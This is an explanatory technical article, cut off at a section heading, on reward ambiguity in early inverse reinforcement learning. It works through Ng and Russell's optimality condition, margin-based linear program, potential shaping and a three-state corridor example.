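# Reward ambiguity in early inverse reinforcement learning, 1998 to 2010

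## Why one behavior fits many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behavior and a model of the environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward (a number for each situation an agent can be in), and an algorithm searches for the behavior that collects the most reward. In IRL, an analyst starts with observed behavior, such as a driver's routes or a mouse's path through a maze, and infers the rewards that would make that behavior the best available.

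In inverse reinforcement learning, more than one reward function almost always explains the same behavior equally well, and usually infinitely many do. This is called reward ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every behavior equally good, including the one observed. Researchers have known this since they first posed the problem, and between 1998 and 2010 they proposed several ways to choose among the possible reward functions or to manage without choosing.

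### The model and Russell's question

Work on IRL nearly always starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the simplest version the reward depends on the current state alone, R(s); in the most general one it depends on the whole transition, R(s, a, s′). A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total of reward from there on:

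V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s and following π.

With γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate reward, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. To test this, it is enough to check single changes of action, because a policy is optimal exactly when no such change, followed by a return to the policy, would raise the value from any state. A reward rationalizes a behavior if the behavior is optimal under it.

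Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the inverse question its name and its modern form. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) defined the task as determining the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what it senses where these matter, and a model of the environment if one exists. He took for granted that the agent optimizes something and that there is a particular reward to find. He also allowed for varied circumstances, but most of the algorithms of the following decade used behavior from a single environment. A good part of the ambiguity comes from that restriction.

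Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell's 1998 paper with suggesting that IRL could supply computational models of human and animal behavior, which are hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, listed both this purpose, finding the reward that a natural system optimizes, and a more practical one, acquiring skilled behavior from an expert.

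In reward learning, the analyst wants to know the reward of the demonstrator, the person or agent whose behavior the analyst observes. For example, a psychologist may want to know whether the mouse is after the food or only avoiding the light. A reward that reproduces every step the mouse took is still incorrect if it isn't the mouse's actual reward. In apprenticeship learning, the analyst wants a policy that performs well, and the reward is at most a means of getting it. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as natural cases, because people do them easily but would find it difficult to write down the reward. An engineer can build a walking robot this way without knowing why people walk as they do.

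Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat ambiguity as harmless in an application if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result there. Someone who only wants an optimal policy for the environment in which the demonstrations took place can tolerate a great deal of ambiguity, much more than someone who wants to explain the demonstrator or predict what the demonstrator would do elsewhere.

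### A corridor with three states

In a small example, three states stand in a row, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. The agent can go left or right, and a move off either end leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.5. The observer knows that the demonstrator goes right in all three states. Which state rewards (r₁, r₂, r₃) make this behavior optimal?

The first step is to find the value of each state when the agent always goes right. An agent that starts in state 3 stays there forever, and one that starts in either of the other two states walks to state 3.

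V(3) = r₃ + ½V(3), so V(3) = 2r₃

V(2) = r₂ + ½V(3) = r₂ + r₃

V(1) = r₁ + ½V(2) = r₁ + ½(r₂ + r₃)

Now apply the test for optimality in each state. In state 3, going right keeps the agent in 3 and going left takes it to 2, so right is a best action when V(3) ≥ V(2). That is 2r₃ ≥ r₂ + r₃, or r₃ ≥ r₂. In state 1, right leads to 2 and left stays in 1, so the condition is V(2) ≥ V(1). This gives r₂ + r₃ ≥ r₁ + ½(r₂ + r₃), or r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁. In state 2 the choice is between 3 and 1, and V(3) ≥ V(1) works out to 3r₃ ≥ 2r₁ + r₂. This last inequality adds nothing, because the other two already imply it: 2r₁ + r₂ is at most (r₂ + r₃) + r₂, which is at most 3r₃. So always going right is optimal exactly when

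r₃ ≥ r₂ and r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁.

In 2000, Ng and Russell derived the general formula, for any finite MDP, for the set of rewards that make a given behavior optimal. In the corridor, two inequalities define this set, and very different rewards satisfy them. The table shows the check for five rewards. Its last column gives the best behavior once a wall separates states 2 and 3, so that a step right from state 2 leaves the agent there.

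| Reward (r₁, r₂, r₃) | r₃ ≥ r₂ | r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁ | Best behavior from states 1 and 2 with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | Anything |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 ≥ 1 | 2 ≥ 2 | Anything |
| (0, 0, 1), "seek state 3" | 1 ≥ 0 | 1 ≥ 0 | Anything |
| (−1, 0, 0), "avoid state 1" | 0 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ −2 | Go to state 2 and stay there |
| (0.4, 0, 1) | 1 ≥ 0 | 1 ≥ 0.8 | Go to state 1 and stay there |

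Once the wall blocks the way to state 3, an agent that seeks only state 3 has no reason to prefer state 1 or state 2, because neither gives it any reward. An agent that avoids state 1 still leaves that state if it starts there, and then stays in state 2. Before the wall was added, the demonstrator's behavior fit both rewards. The agent in the last row gets the most reward in state 3 and a little in state 1, so when it can't reach state 3 it moves left to state 1, which is the opposite of what the agent that avoids state 1 would do.

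The two inequalities make r₃ the largest entry, possibly in a tie. Leaving aside rewards that are the same in every state, one can therefore shift and stretch any reward in the set until r₃ is 1 and the smallest entry is 0. The result has the form (0, b, 1) with b anywhere from 0 to 1, or (a, 0, 1) with a anywhere from 0 to ½. "Seek state 3" is (0, 0, 1), where the two families meet, and "avoid state 1" becomes (0, 1, 1), the far end of the first family. The behavior therefore implies that no state is better than state 3 and that, if state 1 is better than state 2, its reward is at most halfway between those of states 2 and 3. It does not determine whether state 1 is better than state 2, which is the only thing that matters after the wall goes up.

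A common argument for IRL, made by Arora and Doshi, is that a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while a reward function carries over to the new setting. This is true of the demonstrator's own reward but need not be true of every reward that fits the demonstrator's behavior. Someone who learned (0, 0, 1) from a demonstrator whose reward was (0.4, 0, 1) could explain the behavior in the corridor perfectly but could not usefully predict it in the corridor with a wall.

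Under the table's reward (0, 0, 0), the demonstrator's behavior is optimal, but so is every other behavior, and it would be odd for an indifferent agent to go right every time. The optimality criterion doesn't account for this, because it only tests whether the agent could have done better. A model in which the demonstrator chooses with some noise can account for it, because an indifferent agent would then go left about half the time. Theorists settled what noisy behavior reveals, and under which assumptions, only after 2010.

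### Constants, units and the zero reward

The rewards that fit a behavior differ for several reasons, and some of the differences are trivial. Adding the same constant c to the reward of every state raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies does not change. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking. Both of the corridor's inequalities still hold after these changes.

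Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general statement for rewards on states: for any α > 0 and any constant c, the rewards R and αR + c have the same optimal policies in every environment on the same states. They compare the scale to a choice between dollars and cents, and the constant to background income that arrives whatever the agent does. Their remedy is the one used on the corridor above, to rescale each reward until it runs from 0 to 1, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) turns into (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). In this setting nothing about the demonstrator goes missing in the process. (The constant is innocent only if the process never ends. Where an agent can finish an episode early, a bonus for every step is a reason to dawdle.)

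A constant reward fits any behavior in any environment, so no amount of observation can exclude it. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm guaranteed to recognize every indifferent agent would have to fail on all other agents, since an indifferent agent may happen to behave just like an agent with a goal. Their definition of success therefore lets an algorithm return any answer when the true reward is constant. This convention is sensible, but an analyst who sets the constant reward aside is assuming that the demonstrator cares about something, which the behavior alone does not establish.

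### Potential shaping

Work on speeding up learning revealed a less obvious kind of ambiguity. Designers often add small extra rewards to guide a learning program towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can backfire. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a program that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, collecting the reward on half of each lap.

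Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping adds to the reward the difference in a potential function Φ between successive states, with the later state's potential discounted. "Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" proves that this never changes which policies are optimal, whatever Φ is. Using differences keeps a bicycle rider, for example, from profiting by riding in circles, because the potential gained on the way towards the goal is lost on the way back and a full circle earns no net shaping reward.

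The proof takes a few lines. Follow any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … for T steps and add up the discounted shaping terms:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

As T grows, the first term goes to zero if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, so the whole effect of the shaping on an endless path is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. In expectation over paths, each policy's value changes from V^π(s) to V^π(s) − Φ(s). At any given state, this shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so the best policies stay best. Klassen's slides derive the same identity from the Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to those of its successors, and add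 that shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies, because the gaps between policies do not change.

Ng and colleagues also show a converse. If F is not a difference of potentials, adding it may make the optimal policy suboptimal, unless one knows more about the MDP. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, note that the 1999 argument requires complete ignorance of the dynamics, so that a jump from any state to any other might be possible. They prove the converse under a much weaker condition, roughly that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent might be able to control which one it reaches. A grid with walls in unknown places meets this condition, even though the agent cannot jump between arbitrary cells.

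The zero reward shows why the converse holds. Every policy is optimal under it, so a safe F must leave every policy optimal. The discounted total of F from a given state must therefore be the same along every path the agent could choose. If we write this total as −Φ(s), it equals the first step plus the discounted remainder, so −Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′). Rearranging gives the shaping formula.

In IRL, this means that an observer of optimal behavior cannot distinguish a shaped reward from its original, no matter how the observer changes the environment. Yet the two rewards can look very different. In the corridor, for example, "seek state 3" has rewards (0, 0, 1) and values ½, 1 and 2. Using these values as the potential gives a shaped reward of 0 for every move to the right. A move to the left earns −¼ in state 1, −¾ in state 2 and −½ in state 3. The original reward describes an agent that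 wants to be in a certain place, while the shaped reward describes one that dislikes going left. Both fully account for the same optimal behavior, so that behavior cannot show which reward is the real one.

The second description is not available if rewards must depend on the state alone. For the shaped reward R(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to be a function of s, the potential must be the same for all the states the agent can choose to reach from s. In the corridor, state 1 leads to 1 or 2, so Φ(1) = Φ(2), and state 2 leads to 1 or 3, so Φ(1) = Φ(3). The potential is therefore constant, and shaping only adds −(1 − γ)Φ to the reward in every state, which is the same change of baseline as before. Most environments force the potential to be constant in this way. An exception is a chessboard where every move leads to a square of the other color. If the potential has one value on black squares and another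 on white, shaping adds a different amount to the reward on each color, and the shaped reward still depends on the state alone.

The choice of a class of rewards, usually stated in one line of the notation section, already removes some of the ambiguity by assumption. A reward on states assumes that the demonstrator cares about where it is, not how it moves. That may well be right for a mouse looking for food, but it is wrong for a driver who hates left turns, unless the analyst includes the turn in the description of the state.

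### States never visited, and rival goals

In the corridor example, the observer knew the demonstrator's action in every state. Usually an observer has only some runs. Suppose there is a single run, which begins in state 2, moves to state 3 and stays there. It doesn't show what the demonstrator would do in state 1, so the conditions relax to r₃ ≥ r₂ and r₃ ≥ r₁. A reward such as (0.9, 0, 1), which failed before, now fits. An agent with this reward would walk right from state 2, but in state 1 it would stay, because staying is worth 1.8 and walking right only 1.4.

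Even so, the reward of state 1 cannot exceed r₃, because the demonstrator would then have gone left from state 2, and it did not. Skalse and colleagues find that this pattern is general. If an optimal agent could have reached a state but avoided it, that state's reward can vary greatly as long as it stays too low to make going there the better choice, while the reward of a state the agent could not have reached can be anything. Gleave and Toyer accordingly distinguish two kinds of difference between rewards. Differences in scale and shaping never change the optimal policy, so an analyst can ignore them. Other differences do change it, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration covered.

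Rival goals are the hardest source of ambiguity to dismiss, because they persist even when the observer has seen the full policy and has settled on units and a class of rewards. They already appear in the corridor example. Amin and Singh give a richer case, a grid with walls in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. This policy is optimal if only x has value, which is the obvious reading. It is also optimal if a second square, y, has a smaller value and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x happens to run that way. Moving the walls can distinguish the two readings. In one altered maze, the agent's behavior shows that y has value. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives the observer some information about y's value relative to x's.

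Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, since a better experiment can reduce it. They use representational unidentifiability for the ambiguity due to the zero reward and changes of unit, which no experiment can remove, and they regard it as superficial. This seems right for units. It is less clear for potential shaping, which barely arises in their framework because they define rewards on states. Two rewards that differ only by shaping could be described as "wants to be there" and "dislikes going left", which most people would consider different beliefs about somebody.

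The converse of the shaping theorem covers only additions that preserve the optimal policy whatever the original reward, so it does not limit which rewards fit a single demonstrator's behavior. That demonstrator has one reward, and many other changes to it would leave the best policy the same. In the corridor, for example, the rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 0.1) both make always going right the only optimal policy, but no shaping or rescaling turns one into the other.

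### The same question in control theory

Engineers had met a version of the problem more than thirty years before Russell named it. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy, and a performance index is a reward, usually with the sign reversed so that the controller minimizes it. Because Kalman asked for all the indices rather than the right one, ambiguity was part of the problem from the outset. He derived explicit conditions for optimality for a linear system with a linear control law, a single control variable and quadratic losses. These conditions could rule out some control laws because he had restricted the losses. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the index may also include a term that multiplies state by control, every linear system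 whose control depends only on its current state is optimal for some index, so calling such a system optimal conveys no information about it. The same thing happens in an MDP when the reward can depend on the action, since a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for everything else makes any behavior optimal. Other engineers applied the inverse problem to human operators in manual control. They assumed that the operator was trying to optimize something and set out to compute what it was, which made the performance index a hypothesis about a person.

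### Picking a reward and making a claim

An algorithm that must return one reward from a set like the corridor's needs a rule for choosing it. The rule may be only a convenience. The designer needs some reward to compute a policy, and the rule breaks the tie among candidates that all make the demonstrated policy optimal. In that case, the fair test is how well the resulting policy performs, even if the demonstrator's real reward was a different one. Alternatively, the rule may express a claim about the demonstrator, for instance that people pursue few goals, or that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The returned reward is then a conclusion about the demonstrator's real reward, and it can be false even if it fits every observation.

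The same formula can serve as a practical rule for choosing a reward or as a claim about the agent, and it is not always clear from a paper which is meant. Amin and Singh describe much of the earlier work as heuristics that prefer certain rewards as better explanations of behavior than others, but a heuristic only has to be useful, while an explanation has to be true. Suppose a program observes the corridor and reports (0, 0, 1) because it favors rewards with few nonzero entries. If the reward is given to a robot that will walk the same corridor, that preference needs no further justification. If a psychologist uses the reward to conclude that the subject wants to reach state 3, the preference becomes an assumption about the subject, which the psychologist should test by building the wall and observing what the subject does.

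## 2000: the full set of rewards and the choice by margin

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented three algorithms for IRL at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2000. In their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they proved a theorem that describes every reward under which an observed policy is optimal. They saw the size of this set as a key issue for all three algorithms and called it degeneracy. They also gave a rule for picking a single reward from the set, but they called the considerations behind it "natural heuristics".

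### Deriving the condition

Suppose the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy π, and rewards depend on the state alone. Write the rewards as a column of numbers R, one for each state, and the values under π as a column V. Let P_π be the table whose row for state s lists the chances of landing in each state after the demonstrator's action in s. By the Bellman equation, the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

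V = R + γP_π V, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1, because it equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, whose terms shrink towards zero. Multiplying this sum by R gives the reward now, plus the discounted reward expected one step ahead, and so on.

Now let P_a be the table for an agent that takes action a in every state. Taking a once in state s and then returning to π is worth R(s) plus γ times the entry for s in P_a V. The policy is optimal exactly when no such single change helps. Since R(s) appears on both sides of the comparison and γ is a positive factor, both drop out, which leaves P_π V ≥ P_a V in every row. Substituting the formula for V gives the condition of Ng and Russell:

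(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, go through the same steps. Everything to the left of R comes from the environment and the demonstrator's policy, so each row is one linear inequality in the unknown rewards. For the three-state corridor, this gives the earlier inequalities in a slightly different form:

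state 1: ½r₂ + ½r₃ − r₁ ≥ 0

state 2: 1½r₃ − ½r₂ − r₁ ≥ 0

state 3: r₃ − r₂ ≥ 0.

Any constant reward, including zero, always satisfies the condition because it makes the left side zero in every row. If two rewards satisfy the condition, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. For example, the average of "seek state 3" and "avoid state 1" is (−½, 0, ½), which also satisfies the condition for the corridor.

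The condition can still exclude every reward that differs between states. In a world with two states, A and B, where the agent can stay or switch, a demonstrator might always stay where it starts. Staying in A requires r_A ≥ r_B and staying in B requires r_B ≥ r_A, so only constant rewards fit. A dislike of moving would explain this behavior, but a preference for one of the states would not.

### Requiring a unique optimal policy

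The analyst can rule out an indifferent demonstrator by changing ≥ to >, so that the demonstrated action must be strictly better than every other action. This excludes zero and constant rewards, under which all actions tie.

In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) treat each row of the condition as a point in space and each reward as a plane through the origin. A reward makes the policy uniquely optimal if all the points lie strictly on one side of its plane. If one such plane exists, it can tilt slightly without touching a point, so infinitely many rewards make the policy uniquely optimal, even if rewards that differ only in scale count as one. If none exists, as with the demonstrator that never moves, no reward makes the policy uniquely optimal.

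In the corridor, the strict conditions are r₃ > r₂ and r₂ + r₃ > 2r₁, which remove only the boundary of the set of rewards. They exclude "avoid state 1", or (−1, 0, 0), because an agent with that reward would not mind stepping back from state 3 to state 2. But they allow (−1, 0, 0.001), which describes almost the same agent. They also allow (0, 0, 0.001), which is nearly the zero reward, although rescaling turns it into "seek state 3".

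### The linear program

To choose among the remaining rewards, Ng and Russell looked for one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from others. In each state, they took the gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one, and they added these gaps over all states. They also preferred small rewards. The resulting problem is to maximize

Σ_s min_{a ≠ π(s)} [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

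subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state.

Without the bound R_max, the sum could grow forever, because doubling a reward doubles every gap. The analyst also chooses λ, a number of at least zero that sets the penalty per unit of reward. This L1 penalty tends to produce rewards of exactly zero, because a state keeps a nonzero reward only if that reward widens the gaps by more than the penalty, and the penalty per unit is the same for small rewards as for large ones.

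A linear program maximizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. The minimum and the absolute values above are not linear, but extra variables can replace them. Each state s gets a number t that is at most every gap at s, and a number u that is at least both R(s) and −R(s). Maximizing the sum of the t's minus λ times the sum of the u's gives the same answer. Zhu and colleagues wrote the program in about thirty lines of code, and it took 1.65 seconds on a grid of 256 squares.

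### Solving the corridor

The corridor has only two actions, so the next best action is always to go left. Adding up its three gaps gives 3r₃ − r₂ − 2r₁, and with a bound of 1 the task is to maximize

3r₃ − r₂ − 2r₁ − λ(|r₁| + |r₂| + |r₃|).

Each reward enters this expression separately, so one can set them one at a time and then check the optimality condition. Lowering r₁ from 0 to −1 widens the gaps by 2 but adds a penalty of λ, so it increases the expression as long as λ is below 2. Lowering r₂ to −1 increases it only when λ is below 1, and raising r₃ to 1 does so when λ is below 3. All the resulting rewards satisfy the optimality condition. The table also shows them rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the best behavior once a wall separates states 2 and 3.

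| λ | Reward returned | Rescaled | Best behavior from states 1 and 2 with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | Anything |
| Between 1 and 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, ½, 1) | Go to state 2 and stay there |
| Between 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | Anything |
| Above 3 | (0, 0, 0) | Constant | Anything |

The demonstrator behaves identically in all four rows. An analyst who sets λ to 1.5 reports that the demonstrator likes state 1 less than state 2, while one who sets it to 2.5 reports that the demonstrator is indifferent between them. The behavior is not evidence for either report over the other. When λ is exactly 1, 2 or 3, the neighboring rewards and all those between them tie, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

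The rescaled column shows that the rewards (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) differ only by a constant and a change of units. They describe the same preferences, yet the penalty is three times as large for the first, because the sum of absolute values depends on where the analyst puts zero. Zhu and colleagues mention that one may require rewards between 0 and R_max if there is reason to think they are never negative. In the corridor, this bound changes the result even though any reward between −1 and 1 has an equivalent between 0 and 1. The program then returns (0, 0, 1) for every λ below 3, and never returns a reward for a demonstrator that dislikes state 1.

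The program does not return a reward that ranks state 1 above state 2, such as (0.4, 0, 1), for any value of λ, even if that is the demonstrator's true reward. The objective favors wide gaps, and under this reward going right from state 1 beats staying by only 0.1, compared with 0.5 under "seek state 3".

Fischer (2012) explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the program returns zero everywhere when λ is above a threshold, and that a value just below the threshold gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for a value of λ at which the program is certain to return zero everywhere. With two actions, this value is the largest slope of the summed gap in any single reward, ignoring signs. The corridor's slopes are −2, −1 and 3, so the value is 3, as in the table. Zhu and colleagues also automate the search for λ by repeatedly halving an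 interval. Setting λ just below the threshold spares the analyst from choosing an arbitrary number, but in the corridor it always leads to (0, 0, 1), whether the demonstrator's real reward is that one, (−1, 0, 0.1) or (0.4, 0, 1).

Analysts who agree on wide gaps and small rewards can still choose different rewards. Komanduru and Honorio require every gap to be at least 1 and then take the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the corridor this gives (−½, 0, 1), whose gaps are 1, 2 and 1. After the wall went up, an agent with this reward would go to state 2, whereas an agent with the recipe's reward could do anything. The rewards differ because the recipe adds the gaps together, while Komanduru and Honorio set a minimum for each gap.

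### Rewards built from features

A table with one reward per state is impossible when there are infinitely many states, as there are for a car with a continuous position and speed. For such cases the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features,

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s),

where each φ is a known function of the state and the weights α are the unknowns. Values add up in the same way. If V₁ is the value the policy would have if φ₁ alone were the reward, and so on, then V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d. The optimality condition therefore remains linear in the weights. It now has to hold at infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks it at a finite sample of them.

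The features create a new difficulty, since there may be no nonzero combination of them that makes the demonstrated policy optimal. As Fischer describes, Ng and Russell allowed violations but counted them double. A gap of x adds x to the objective if it is positive and 2x if it is negative. The factor of 2 was a heuristic choice. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1. The objective no longer includes the L1 penalty, so any simplicity in the reward comes from the analyst's list of features.

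In the corridor, that factor can change which reward the algorithm returns. Suppose the only feature is being in state 2, so that the reward has the form (0, α, 0). The three gaps are then ½α, −½α and −α, and every nonzero α makes at least one gap negative, which violates the condition. With α = −1 the gaps are −½, ½ and 1. Doubling the negative gap gives a total of −1 + ½ + 1 = ½, which is higher than the total of 0 for α = 0. The algorithm therefore returns a negative reward for state 2, even though the demonstrator walks into state 2 from state 1. If the negative gap were multiplied by four instead, the total would be −½ and the algorithm would return the zero reward.

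### Sampled trajectories

In the version that Ng and Russell considered more realistic, the observer has only a finite number of runs and looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's policy has the highest expected value from the starting state. The algorithm first computes the discounted total of each feature along each run, φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + …, and averages these totals over the runs. For any candidate weights, the weighted sum of the averages estimates the demonstrator's value.

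The algorithm then simulates a random policy to compare with the demonstrator and computes the same averages for it. A linear program finds the weights that give the demonstrator the largest advantage over this policy, again counting violations double. An ordinary reinforcement learning method computes the best policy for the new reward, and the algorithm adds it to the policies being compared with the demonstrator. The cycle repeats until the analyst is satisfied with the reward.

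In the earlier corridor example, the single run goes from state 2 to state 3. If the features mark the three states, the demonstrator's discounted totals are (0, 1, 1). If the initial rival always goes left, its totals are (1, 1, 0), and the demonstrator's value exceeds the rival's by α₃ − α₁. The program sets α₁ to −1 and α₃ to 1, but α₂ does not affect the difference and can take any value from −1 to 1. For any value below 1, the best policy from state 2 is to go right, as the demonstrator does, so another round adds no information. The method has reproduced the behavior, but the reward of state 2 is still an arbitrary value returned by the software.

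The problem persists in current work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out that inverse reinforcement learning programs that impose only constraints leave the choice of reward to the solver, which may return a degenerate one depending on the objective or the tie-breaking rule.

The margin also has a different meaning in this version. With a full policy, the program compares the demonstrator's action in every state with a single departure from it, whereas with sampled runs it compares whole policies, and only those the algorithm has generated so far. The reward it returns can therefore depend on the random starting policy and on when the analyst stops.

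### The experiments

Ng and Russell demonstrated the algorithms on simple problems with finite or continuous state spaces. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation by Shaz-5, describes three of these problems.

An agent travels across a 5 by 5 grid from the lower left corner to the upper right, where it stays. It moves in the four compass directions, with a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. The algorithm receives the policy and the transition probabilities and has to recover the reward. The reimplementation obtained a close approximation to the true reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, beside a picture of a reward from the paper, notes that only one state in the original has any reward and that the estimates become simpler as λ rises.

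The mountain car is a standard test in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 for every step until the car arrives, with no discounting. The state consists of position and velocity, but the candidate rewards depend only on position and are weighted sums of 26 bell-shaped functions. According to Shaz-5, the recovered reward captures the structure of the true reward.

The method for sampled runs was tested on a continuous version of the grid, a 1-by-1 square. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, with some noise, and the true reward is 1 in a 0.2-by-0.2 square in one corner and 0 elsewhere. The candidate rewards are again sums of bell-shaped functions, now in two dimensions. Shaz-5 calls the solutions reasonable.

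These experiments show that the algorithms run and can find a reward close to the true one. But they are a mild test of the heuristics, because the experimenters wrote the true rewards themselves. Both grids have a single rewarded region, so a penalty that favors few nonzero rewards should do well on them. Restricting the car's reward to position rules out any explanation in terms of speed. None of the three demonstrators combines a strong preference with several weak ones, and the corridor program gets the preferences of such agents wrong.

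Zhu and colleagues later tested the tabular program on a 16 by 16 grid with a 10% chance of a random move, setting λ to 2 and the bound to 100. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the two are proportional and a random reward scores about 0. The best action under the recovered reward matched the demonstrator's in 94% of states. The other 6% are presumably ties or rounding errors, because the constraints force the demonstrated policy to be optimal. The algorithm was given the complete policy and the exact environment, so neither missing data nor noise can explain why the recovered reward differed from the true one.

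The program is less reliable when the analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio generated thirty random MDPs with 5 states and 5 actions and thirty more with 7 of each, estimated the transitions from samples, and checked whether the reward still made the demonstrated policy optimal under the true transitions. Their own method succeeded almost every time once it had enough samples, while Ng and Russell's program succeeded far less often. This is probably because the program adds up the gaps, so its solution can have a gap of zero in one state if the gaps elsewhere are wider. A small error in the estimates can then mean that the demonstrated action is not optimal in that state. The test checked only the policy, so it does not show whether either method came closer to the demonstrator's reward.

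Zhu and colleagues also considered a demonstrator that switches between goals. Often no single reward makes all its actions optimal, and the program is then likely to return a reward of zero. They simulated an agent chasing a reward that moved 48 times over 2,022 actions, and fitted a separate reward to each stretch between moves. The highest estimated reward was in the right place every time, but the researchers had given the program the time of each move.

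### The reasons for large margins and small rewards

Ng and Russell wanted a reward that distinguishes the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. In Fischer's account, this means favoring rewards under which any single departure from the policy greatly reduces the total reward. Such a reward is sensible for training a robot, because a learner that only approximates the best policy is then less likely to settle on a different one. But that is not evidence that the demonstrator would have lost much by departing from the policy. A driver who chooses between two routes of almost equal length would lose little by taking the other, and a method that maximizes the gap between them will tend to exaggerate the driver's preference. Margin methods from 2006 onward required wider gaps for alternatives that differed more from the demonstration.

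The argument for small rewards is that they are simpler, and a simpler reward is preferable if all else is equal. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Martin calls small rewards "more natural". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the preference as a form of regularization, which in statistics means penalizing complicated models. Regularization usually keeps a model from fitting the noise in its data, and one can choose the strength of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data. With a complete and optimal policy, there is no noise to fit. Holding back some of the behavior doesn't help either, because every reward that satisfies the condition is consistent with all of it. To learn whether λ = 1.5 or λ = 2.5 better explains the demonstrator in the corridor, one would have to build the wall and observe what the demonstrator does.

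Komanduru and Honorio describe both of the 2000 paper's preferences as choices made to get a unique solution. People and animals may in fact pursue few goals at a time, but the paper does not defend the preference for simplicity with a psychological hypothesis of this kind. The Gradient reports that the paper allowed that other heuristics might be useful too. Bayesian researchers later interpreted this kind of penalty on complex rewards as a prior belief about the reward, which can be wrong.

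The heuristics suit apprenticeship learning better than reward learning. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture on the paper, accordingly describes the goal as producing "similarly optimal behavior". In reward learning, the answer is the particular reward chosen from the set, and the paper gives only a convenient way to choose it.

More evidence can partly replace a heuristic. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) also selects a reward by its margin, but measures that margin against sample runs of a policy already known to be suboptimal. Ng and Russell's program treats every action the demonstrator did not take as one to keep far away from, including those it nearly took.

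## 2004 to 2008: guarantees on performance without recovering the reward

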